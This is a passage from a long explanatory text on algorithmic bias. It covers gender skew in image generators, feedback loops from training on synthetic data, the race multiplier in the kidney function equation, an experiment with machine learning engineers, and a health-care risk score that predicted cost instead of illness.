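| Prompts with captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the most similarly worded captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts with similarly worded captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 |
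| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the amplification, because many of those captions specified a gender. Amplification was still only 2.05 points for the captions that did not. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch between captions and prompts, though some remains unexplained. The study excluded occupations where the majority gender changed between the training data and the output.

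This is good evidence about the cause, but it does not help people who write short prompts, such as someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. The skew enters through the data, because caption writers tend not to mention gender when an engineer is a man. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the captions to resemble the prompts people actually write.

### Generated workers and real ones

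Most audits compare the pictures with labour statistics instead of the training data. This shows how far the output departs from the real workforce, but not whether the difference comes from the data or the model. The choice of baseline can also reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that fills in missing words and found that its links between occupations and pronouns were exaggerated compared with an even split, but weaker than those in US labour statistics.

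Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the version. The newest version had the smallest gap, but the third had a larger gap than the first two. About 48% of American scientists are women, compared with 1 to 18% of the scientists in the pictures.

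Much of this was a general skew towards men, not an exaggeration of existing differences. Women are 92% of hair stylists, but one version of the software showed women in only 31% of its pictures of hair stylists. If it had exaggerated the real majority, nearly all of those pictures would have shown women.

Commercial systems can differ greatly from each other. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared DALL-E 3, from OpenAI, and Ideogram with Finnish statistics.

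| Occupations, by share of women in Finland | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL-E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% women | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% women | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's pictures matched the workforce in all five groups, so a strong skew is not inevitable. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found the opposite skew in DALL-E, where women made up 78% of chief executives and 82% of doctors and surgeons. The other three systems drew chief executives as men 98 to 100% of the time. An earlier test had found women in only 29.7% of DALL-E 3's pictures of medical professionals. Training data alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two DALL-E results. A company can also adjust prompts without users seeing it,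 in which case the skew would come from the designers. The wording of the tests may also have mattered.

A broader audit, *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), covered 75 professions. The share of men in the pictures followed labour statistics closely, with a correlation of 0.87, but the generators exaggerated the imbalances. Language models also exaggerate them when they invent workers in writing. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that all four models it tested made mostly female occupations more female, and mostly male occupations more male, than they are in the United States.

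More recent systems still have strong defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image mostly drew women when the prompt mentioned no gender, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men. When asked for "a person", the OpenAI system used the two lightest of six skin types 94% of the time and never used the two darkest. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, although women hold 47% of American jobs. Most of those 11 were majority-female occupations.

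### Models trained on generated data

Generated pictures and text end up on the web, where developers collect training data for later models. Suppose the share of cooking pictures that show women is always 10 percentage points higher in a generator's output than in its training data. If the share is 70% in the training data, it will be 80% in the output. A second generator trained only on those pictures will produce 90%, and a third trained only on the second's pictures will produce 100%.

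Real photographs slow this down. If they make up half of each new training set and 70% of them still show women, the share of women in successive generators' images rises to 80%, 85% and 87.5%, but never exceeds 90%. The loop resembles the one in patrol data, except that here the model's outputs become training data directly.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot argued in *Fairness feedback loops* (2024), cited in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports experiments, using a collection of short biographies, in which language models were trained repeatedly on generated text. Differences between demographic groups grew even while the models got better at predicting text, so a developer who watches only the usual measures of quality could miss the problem. The effect was strongest when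 each model learned from its own output. These were controlled experiments, and commercial models also train on a great deal of human writing, which should weaken the effect.

### People who learn from a biased model

People can also pick up a model's bias. In the main experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people did the same task with faces, and each judged 100 groups shown for half a second. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, although only half of the groups were sad. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65% of new groups sad. Human answers are noisier than accurate labels but better than random ones, and the amplification fell between the levels seen with those two kinds of labels.

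Another 50 people then did the task with the network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also shifted, from 50% "sad" at the start to 61% by the last block of trials, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces.

People who instead saw other people's answers showed no such drift. They switched in only 11% of disagreements, and the answers they saw were less biased than the network's. To separate the effect of the stronger bias from that of the AI label, Glickman and Sharot misled two further groups about where the answers came from. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person ended up answering "sad" 55% of the time. Those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI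 also ended at about 55%. So both the stronger bias and the label seem to have contributed.

The researchers ran a similar test with Stable Diffusion. They asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results were white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44% of financial managers. One hundred participants were repeatedly shown photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Between rounds, some participants saw the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half. The share of these participants' choices that went to the white man rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%.

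A rise of six points after such brief exposure is notable, but the participants answered soon afterwards, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. They also had only faces to judge by, whereas a recruiter who follows a biased recommendation usually has an application to read.

The same kind of learning can improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from three simple algorithms. With an accurate one, the average error of their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that exaggerated the movement to the right, their estimates drifted upward. These two algorithms influenced people about equally, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

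## Designers: the kidney function equation and an experiment with 400 engineers

From 1999, the standard equations for kidney function multiplied the result for black patients by a fixed number. Anybody could read this number in the published formula, whereas companies that build image generators rarely publish the choices that shape their pictures.

### What the kidney equation decides

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires an infusion into a vein and carefully timed blood and urine samples, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

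The estimate is called eGFR. A patient with a result below 60 counts as having chronic kidney disease, and doctors should start discussing a transplant when it falls below 30. Doctors also use eGFR to set the doses of some drugs. A low result means worse kidney function, but it also gives the patient earlier access to specialists and treatment.

The most important threshold is a GFR of about 20. In the United States, people start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney once their GFR falls below that level, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. For those whose estimate stays above it, waiting time doesn't start until they need dialysis. The wait averages three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), so starting a year or two earlier makes a real difference.

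### Where the multiplier came from

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the multiplier to a study of 1,628 kidney patients. The study's researchers tested about 16 variables to see which helped predict measured GFR. They found that black patients had more creatinine in their blood than white patients of the same age and sex whose kidneys filtered equally fast. The best-known version of their equation therefore multiplied a black patient's result by 1.21.

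The researchers attributed this to muscle mass. More muscle releases more creatinine, so if two people have the same level in their blood, the kidneys of the more muscular person must be clearing it faster. The researchers wrote that black people have more muscle on average, citing earlier studies. Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies used convenience samples and had no validated way to measure muscle. The equation also did not include muscle mass or diet, either of which might have explained the difference without reference to race.

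The race variable was crude. Study staff assigned each patient's race, probably by looking at skin colour, and counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as white.

In 2009 a research group replaced this equation with a more accurate one, fitted to 8,254 people from ten studies. Measured GFR was 15.9% higher in black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the new multiplier was 1.159. Many of the black participants came from one trial of people with high blood pressure. That trial included no one with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half of its participants earned less than $15,000 a year.

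Researchers found that the equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and that the multiplier made results much too high for people of African ancestry in Europe. If black people everywhere had more creatinine for the same kidney function, the multiplier should have worked in these places too. It seems to have described something about the Americans who were studied, but nobody knows exactly what.

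The number 1.159 came from the data, but the designers chose to make race a variable, give it only two values, and recommend the result for every black patient. Geoffrey Franglen similarly gave his program at St George's an input for non-European names. His data reflected a panel's prejudice, however, while the kidney data were laboratory measurements.

### One patient on either side of the threshold

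For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if black

Suppose a 50-year-old man has a creatinine level of 3.6. The first bracket is 4, 4^−1.209 is 0.187, and the age term is 0.704. If he is white, his eGFR is 141 × 0.187 × 0.704, or 18.6, and he can start collecting waiting time. If he is black, the equation multiplies this by 1.159 and gives 21.5, so he can't. Laboratories usually printed both numbers on the report, one for black patients and one for everybody else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*.

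The black patient reaches 20 only when the result without the multiplier has fallen to 17.3 (20/1.159). If that result falls by 1.5 points a year, he starts to collect waiting time 1.8 years later than a white man with the same blood tests. Mohottige and colleagues cite a similar estimate from a study of 1,658 black patients with kidney disease, who would have reached the threshold 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

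### The 2021 equation and the restored waiting time

In 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a task force, which compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and heard from patients, doctors and trainees. It recommended that every laboratory switch to a new equation without race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* prints it in full, and for the same kind of patient it is:

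eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The 50-year-old man now gets 19.7 whatever his race, down from 21.5 if he is black and up from 18.6 if he is white. He qualifies either way. But a white man of the same age with a creatinine level of 3.5 no longer qualifies, because his result rises from 19.2 to 20.4.

The OPTN, the network that runs the American transplant system, banned the use of race in kidney function calculations for transplant purposes from 27 July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that candidates had already lost. To correct this, the network's board voted unanimously in December 2022 to make hospitals review their lists and backdate the waiting time of black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The rule took effect on 5 January 2023.

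Khazanchi and colleagues found, in a JAMA Internal Medicine study reported by HCPLive, that hospitals obtained extra waiting time for 21,119 candidates. The median gain was 1.7 years, for a total of 51,061 years. Right after the change, the transplant rate for black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then slowly declined. By June 2025, 7,484 of the people with extra time had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One of them, Craig Merritt, got his transplant a few days after learning that he had four more years of credit, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*.

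The study compared rates before and after the policy, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the difference. But rates for candidates of other races did not change significantly when the policy began, which makes the policy the most likely cause. This also suggests that those candidates lost little, although a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to others.

In the year after the order, only 32% of black candidates' listings received extra time, according to CU Anschutz. To prove that the old equation had delayed a patient, a hospital needed blood tests from years earlier. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a hospital with 274 eligible black patients. The hospital obtained extra time for 109 of them, but 104 lacked the laboratory records. Some people first learn that they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail, so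 they have no earlier results to correct. The remedy therefore worked best for patients who already had regular medical care.

### How wrong was the old equation?

The measurements support a weaker claim about the multiplier than the one in most news reports, which say that it made black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. The developers of the 2021 equation compared several equations with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them black. The table gives the median error in GFR points, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high.

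| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, with the multiplier dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| 2021, without race, using creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 |

The old equation slightly overestimated black patients' kidney function. When the developers adjusted for differences in how studies had measured GFR, that error disappeared, but the equation then underestimated everyone else's kidney function. The difference between the groups remained about 3 points. Many hospitals at first just deleted the multiplier, which underestimated black patients' kidney function by more than the old equation had overestimated it.

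The comparison also has little bearing on transplants, because only 14 of the 579 black participants had a measured GFR below 30. It is hard to tell from so few people whether a black patient with a result of 21.5 from the old equation had better kidney function than a white patient with 18.6.

The 2021 equation fits one curve to two groups whose creatinine differs at the same GFR. The curve runs between them, so the result is too low for one group and too high for the other. Its position depends on who took part in the studies, about a third of whom were black. When the developers varied this share from 0 to 100%, a higher share reduced the error for black patients and increased it for others, but the difference between the groups stayed the same. Even with race removed from the formula, the designers still had to choose the mix of people in the data, and that choice affects the groups differently.

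A better solution is to also measure cystatin C, another substance in the blood that shows how well the kidneys filter. It depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine does. Adding it to the equation shrank the difference between the groups to 3 points without using race. The task force wanted laboratories to measure it more often, but creatinine tests are cheap and already routine.

### Errors that moved to other patients

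Removing the multiplier changed many people's diagnoses. The developers projected that the 2021 equation would raise the number of black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 4.6 million to 5.2 million and lower the number among other adults from 25.2 million to 22.0 million. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, gives a higher figure for the decrease among other adults, with 5.5 million losing the diagnosis. Some of them may be better off without it, but others may miss early treatment.

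Evidence from Europe is mixed. Up to 29% of the patients in *When equations disagree* no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the new equation. In Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups and found almost no change in who was classified as ill. That study covered the general adult population up to age 70, most of whom have kidney function far from any diagnostic threshold.

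An estimate that is too low can also harm black patients. Doctors might give them too little chemotherapy, refuse them the diabetes drug metformin, or leave them out of clinical trials. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, argue that the multiplier was meant to keep the estimates calibrated, and that underestimating black patients' kidney function risks overtreatment. They accept that policy makers may want to give black patients a larger share of kidneys, but think they should address that trade-off directly rather than through an inaccurate estimate of kidney function.

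This argument is strong on measurement but weaker as a defence of the old waiting list, because two people with the same GFR today may not have the same need. Black Americans develop kidney failure two to four times as often as white Americans. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* mentions research suggesting that their disease also progresses faster and that doctors refer them later. The researcher Elaine Ku found that the creatinine equation without race might narrow the racial difference in waiting time before dialysis the most. The more accurate equation with cystatin C would leave some of that difference.

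So the best equation for estimating GFR may not be the best one for allocating kidneys. One solution is to estimate GFR as accurately as possible and then set the rules of the waiting list with need in mind. An earlier study by Ku found that letting black patients join the list at a slightly higher level of kidney function might make access more equal.

### When a race term helps the disadvantaged group

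A variable for race can also correct for poor data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the prediction of bowel cancer, for which family history is a risk factor. Doctors record family history less reliably for black patients, some of whom were never asked or do not know. A record that shows no family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a black patient.

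In a made-up example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group have a close relative who had bowel cancer. Those 200 have a 6% risk of getting it themselves, and everyone else has a 1% risk. Doctors record the family history of all 200 in group A but only 50 in group B. That leaves 800 people in group A and 950 in group B without a recorded history. The 800 have a 1% risk, but the 950 have an average risk of 1.8% because 150 of them have a close relative who had the disease. A model that ignores group estimates a 1.4% risk for all 1,750. If the hospital screens people whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, it will screen none of them. A model that includes group would recommend screening the 950 in group B.

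Zink and colleagues found this pattern in records of 77,836 adults from the American South. Black participants reported a family history less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%), although slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no difference for black participants.

The researchers then built two models, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Adding race raised the black share of the riskier half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black people made up 69.1% of the whole sample, so they were underrepresented among those likely to be screened under the model without race and overrepresented under the model with it.

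However, the model with race ranked people only slightly better, and incomplete family histories are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Black participants may also have had worse access to screening, which can find growths before they turn into cancer. Zink and colleagues still found the result after accounting for income, education and insurance. They caution that a race term may not help if the label is biased, and that the real remedy is better data.

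The effect of a race term therefore depends on the algorithm. In the cancer model, the term made black patients look sicker, which got them more care, while in the kidney equation it made them look healthier, which delayed care. A federal review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), lists the kidney equation among the algorithms that preserved or worsened disparities. It also found three studies in which algorithms that used race or ethnicity reduced disparities, including one of a revised system for allocating kidneys.

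Taking race out of a formula does not undo earlier choices about the data either. Lung specialists recently replaced separate reference values for each race with a single average. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), both sets of values come from the same measurements, which laboratories around the world had collected for various purposes. At some sites, investigators had put every participant in the same racial category. The average still uses those categories, because it gives each of four racial groups equal weight.

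### An experiment with 400 engineers

The kidney equation is a single case, so it can't show how much bias designers usually add. Measuring that requires giving many designers the same task under different circumstances. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this with about 400 machine learning engineers.

Most of the engineers were attending a training course at a large American research university, where the task was a graded homework assignment with strong incentives to do well. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers with about four years of experience.

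Each engineer had to write an algorithm that used the kind of biographical information found in a job application to predict how well people would do on a maths test. The data came from an international survey of adult skills run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

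- The first got training data with a realistic flaw, in that some kinds of people were more likely to be in it than others.
- The second got data without this flaw.
- The third got the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a short paper in plain language on how to correct for a skewed sample.

Within each group, they also varied the rewards for good performance.

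This design avoids two problems in the earlier cases. Everybody in the survey had taken the same test, so the researchers knew the true score even for people missing from the flawed data, and the final evaluation had no selective labels. The researchers could also repeat Joe Collier's test from St George's on hundreds of programs by changing only a person's gender in the input.

### Better data and harder work

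Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. For example, suppose women in technical jobs score 280 on average, women in other jobs score 240, and there are equally many of each, so the true average for women is 260. If the training data has 20 women from technical jobs and 80 from other jobs, their average is 248. An engineer who trusts this sample will underestimate women's average score by 12 points, even without having any opinion about women and maths.

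An engineer who knows about the problem can correct it by counting each of the 20 women five times and each of the other 80 1.25 times. The 20 and the 80 then each count as 100 people, and the average returns to 260. The paper given to the fourth group explained methods like this.

About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with better data spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues' explanation is that an extra hour of work improves a model more when the data is good. An owner who saves money on data may therefore get a worse model both because the data is poorer and because the engineers put less work into it.

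The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing variance (the random scatter in the predictions) rather than bias. Perhaps it just made the engineers more careful.

Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the resulting algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Methods for reducing bias were known, but a company that hands its staff even a short, correct paper on bias and assumes they will apply it is likely to be disappointed.

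### Whether diverse teams write fairer code

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female and minority engineers wrote less biased code than others. Many people hope that a more diverse workforce will produce less biased algorithms, and the study tested one version of this idea.

The engineers also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links men with careers and women with family. Those who showed less bias on this test did not write less biased code either. This fits the finding about data. In the example with 248 points, the error comes from the sample, and an unprejudiced engineer will reproduce it unless they notice the sample is skewed.

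The experiment provides very little evidence about black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the sample, or around 20 people divided among four groups. The sample was 52% East Asian, 28% white and 15% Indian. Women made up 29%, which gives the comparison by gender a firmer basis.

Diversity did help when the researchers combined predictions. Engineers of the same gender tended to make similar mistakes, and two men were especially likely to be wrong about the same people. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman partly cancelled out their errors.

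The mathematics of averages explains the gain. If two engineers' predictions each have errors with a standard deviation of *s*, and these errors have a correlation of *r*, then the errors of their average have a standard deviation of:

*s* × √((1 + *r*)/2)

Suppose *s* is 10 points. If two engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, as two men's might, averaging their predictions reduces the spread of the errors to 8.9 points. With no correlation, the spread falls to 7.1 points. But if both engineers also predict 12 points too low for women, their average will be 12 points too low, whatever the correlation. Mixed teams can therefore be more accurate without being less biased, unless their members are biased in opposite directions.

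The engineers worked alone, and the researchers formed teams only by combining their finished predictions, so nobody could point out a colleague's mistake. In a real team, one person who understands the technical guidance might persuade the others to use it. This could matter a great deal, because most engineers ignored the guidance when working alone. It is not known whether this happens more often in diverse teams.

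### What the engineers could not choose

The flawed data in this experiment was only a skewed sample. Each score was a real result on a standardised test, marked the same way for everyone. At St George's, the labels themselves reflected the panel's prejudice, so counting some forms more often would not have removed the penalty for names. Engineers might do better or worse with that kind of data, so we can't conclude from this experiment that designers matter little and data matters a lot.

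The contrast between biased programmers and biased data also depends on someone other than the programmers supplying the data, as the researchers did in the experiment. At a company, deciding which records to use, or whether to pay for better ones, is part of the design. The kidney researchers decided whom to recruit and how to record race, and those decisions shaped the data for every later equation. Mortgage lenders face a similar choice when applicants have thin credit files, a case in which Blattner and Nelson found that changing the model hardly helped.

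The most important restriction was that every engineer had to predict the same label, a maths score. None of them could argue that the score is a poor measure of a good employee, choose a different outcome to predict, or decide who would get a job at a given score. Designers have the most power over choices like these. Developers of health-care software created a large racial bias by predicting cost instead of illness, even though their model predicted cost accurately. Companies that tune language models decide which answers to reward.

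Cowgill and colleagues write that their results may be specific to their setting, and that bias may have sources other than prediction errors. Their finding about diversity therefore applies to people carrying out an assignment that somebody else has defined. If people's backgrounds matter mainly when they discuss what to predict and how to use the prediction, this experiment would not have detected the effect.

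## The health-care risk score that predicted cost

Developers of commercial software usually have a say in what it predicts, unlike the engineers who predicted maths scores. The makers of a risk score used across American health care chose to predict medical costs.

### Who gets extra care

Many American health systems run care management programs for people with several serious illnesses. Enrolled patients get a team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

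Outsiders can rarely examine such software, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the inputs, scores and later health records from a large academic hospital that used one of the most common tools. They studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The hospital automatically put forward for enrolment anyone with a score above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who received background information and considered whether to enrol them.

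At the 97th percentile of risk score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

The score selected too few black patients for how ill they were, but anyone who compared only selection rates, the usual starting point of a disparate impact claim, would have concluded that it favoured them. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of black patients' records cleared the cut-off, compared with 2.8% of white patients'. Black patients had 1.9 active conditions on average, and white patients had 1.2.

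Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how much too small the black share of selected patients was by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure became the study's best-known result, but it is probably higher than the share a fair score would produce, because the simulation never gave a place to sick white patients below the cut-off.

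### Equal costs, unequal illness

The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and its predictions were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

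However, cost reflects illness differently for Black and white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was still $1,144.

This is label bias, as with the lender's default flags. One way to write the definition in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022), with *L* for the label, *Q* for the quantity of interest and E for an average, is:

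E[*L* | *Q* = *q*, group A] ≠ E[*L* | *Q* = *q*, group B]

Here *L* is next year's cost and *Q* is illness. Suppose a white patient costs $3,000 a year for each chronic condition and a black patient costs $2,400, a gap of $1,800 at three conditions. The hospital selects everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A white woman and a black woman each have four conditions. The software correctly predicts $12,000 for the white woman and $9,600 for the black woman, so the hospital selects only the white woman. The black woman would need a fifth condition to qualify.

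The software can make this distinction without data on anybody's race. The black woman's claims show fewer visits to specialists and fewer operations, and people with records like that tend to cost less the next year.

Insured patients may still lack transport, childcare or time off work, and these problems are more common among poor people. Race can also affect care directly, through doctors' prejudice or patients' distrust. In an experiment cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. In the hospital's data, black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they often got care late.

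### Why more inputs may not help

Adding race to the software would have changed little. Black and white patients with the same score already cost about the same, so a model of cost had almost nothing left to learn from race. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which race was an input and the problem remained. A model learned to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, using age, race and body mass index. When the researchers also counted cases found by blood test, the model turned out to underestimate the risk in every group, and most of all for black, Asian and Hispanic patients. (A race term can help when the inputs are at fault, as with the family histories in the bowel cancer model.)

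Extra information can make a score that predicts cost worse at identifying the sicker patient. Two patients might each cost $6,000 in one year. One lives near a hospital, has three active conditions and uses $2,000 of care for each. The other lives far away, has four and uses $1,500 for each. If illness fluctuates so that patients move, on average, halfway back towards two active conditions the next year, the nearby patient can expect 2.5 conditions and a cost of $5,000, and the distant patient 3 conditions and a cost of $4,500. A score based only on past cost would rank the two equally, but one that also used distance would rank the distant patient lower, even though that patient can expect more illness.

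If half of the patients with this history live near the hospital, a model that ignores distance predicts $4,750 for both patients. A model that includes distance predicts both costs correctly but ranks the sicker patient below the healthier one.

Among people who are alike in their other features, a feature may be associated with a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that leaving such a feature out improves predictions of the true outcome. The proof assumes that predictions change linearly with the feature, which is always the case for a yes-or-no feature such as "lives far away".

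The rule is hard to apply because a developer can check how distance relates to cost but usually has no direct record of need. It still casts doubt on the common advice to give a model all the available data and rely on training to determine which data matter.

### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested how much the choice of label matters. They trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, excluding race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

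| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them. But the black share of the top group was almost twice as high when the model predicted chronic conditions as when it predicted total cost. The chronic-conditions model's 26.7% is a more realistic guide than the simulation's 46.5%, because that model ranked everybody by predicted illness.

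Counting conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. A condition enters the record only if somebody diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. Coots and colleagues describe a different problem in lung cancer screening, where one label is the number of years of life that a scan is likely to save. Black Americans have shorter lives on average, partly because of disadvantages in income and where they live, so a model may predict a smaller benefit for them.

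### What the doctors corrected

After the study came out, reporters identified the software as Impact Pro, from Optum, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Optum said the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

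Obermeyer and colleagues had already tested how much the doctors' decisions changed who entered the program. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, keeping the same enrolment rate at each score, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

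So the doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. The figures do not measure the doctors' judgment alone, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended. But they give little support to the idea that human review makes the choice of label unimportant.

### Why the industry predicted cost

The health system had good reason to want to know which patients would be expensive, because all the patients in the study belonged to contracts under which it bore some of the financial risk of their treatment. Cost is also an easy label to obtain. Providers bill insurers for nearly everything they do, so there is a dollar record for every patient, while no database records need directly.

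The industry's own standards also favored predicting cost. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted it. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison, just as the model trained on chronic conditions predicted cost less accurately in the table. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies also used cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings.

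UnitedHealth defended the model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues accept part of this argument. The programs exist partly to save money, and it is reasonable to look for savings among the patients who will cost the most.

The defence is weaker than it sounds, because total cost is a poor guide to savings. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A patient awaiting a planned hip replacement will be expensive, but a nurse's phone calls won't make the operation cheaper. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of the spending that a program might prevent, and about 50% more black patients, than the model trained on total cost. Even an owner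 interested only in money therefore had a reason to choose a different label, although finding avoidable costs does not guarantee that a program will prevent them.

Bias entered the score by all three routes, and none of them required anyone to want black patients to get less help. Unequal access to care shaped the data, the designers used cost as a measure of need, and the buyers' financial interests made that choice seem natural.

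### Changing the label

The company repeated the analysis on its national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

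Because Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label, this result is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. It is less impressive as a measure of success, because the new label partly measured health and the test also counted illnesses. It does not show that more black patients got into the programs or that anyone's health improved. The researchers, who worked with the company without pay, hoped to build the improvement into a later version.

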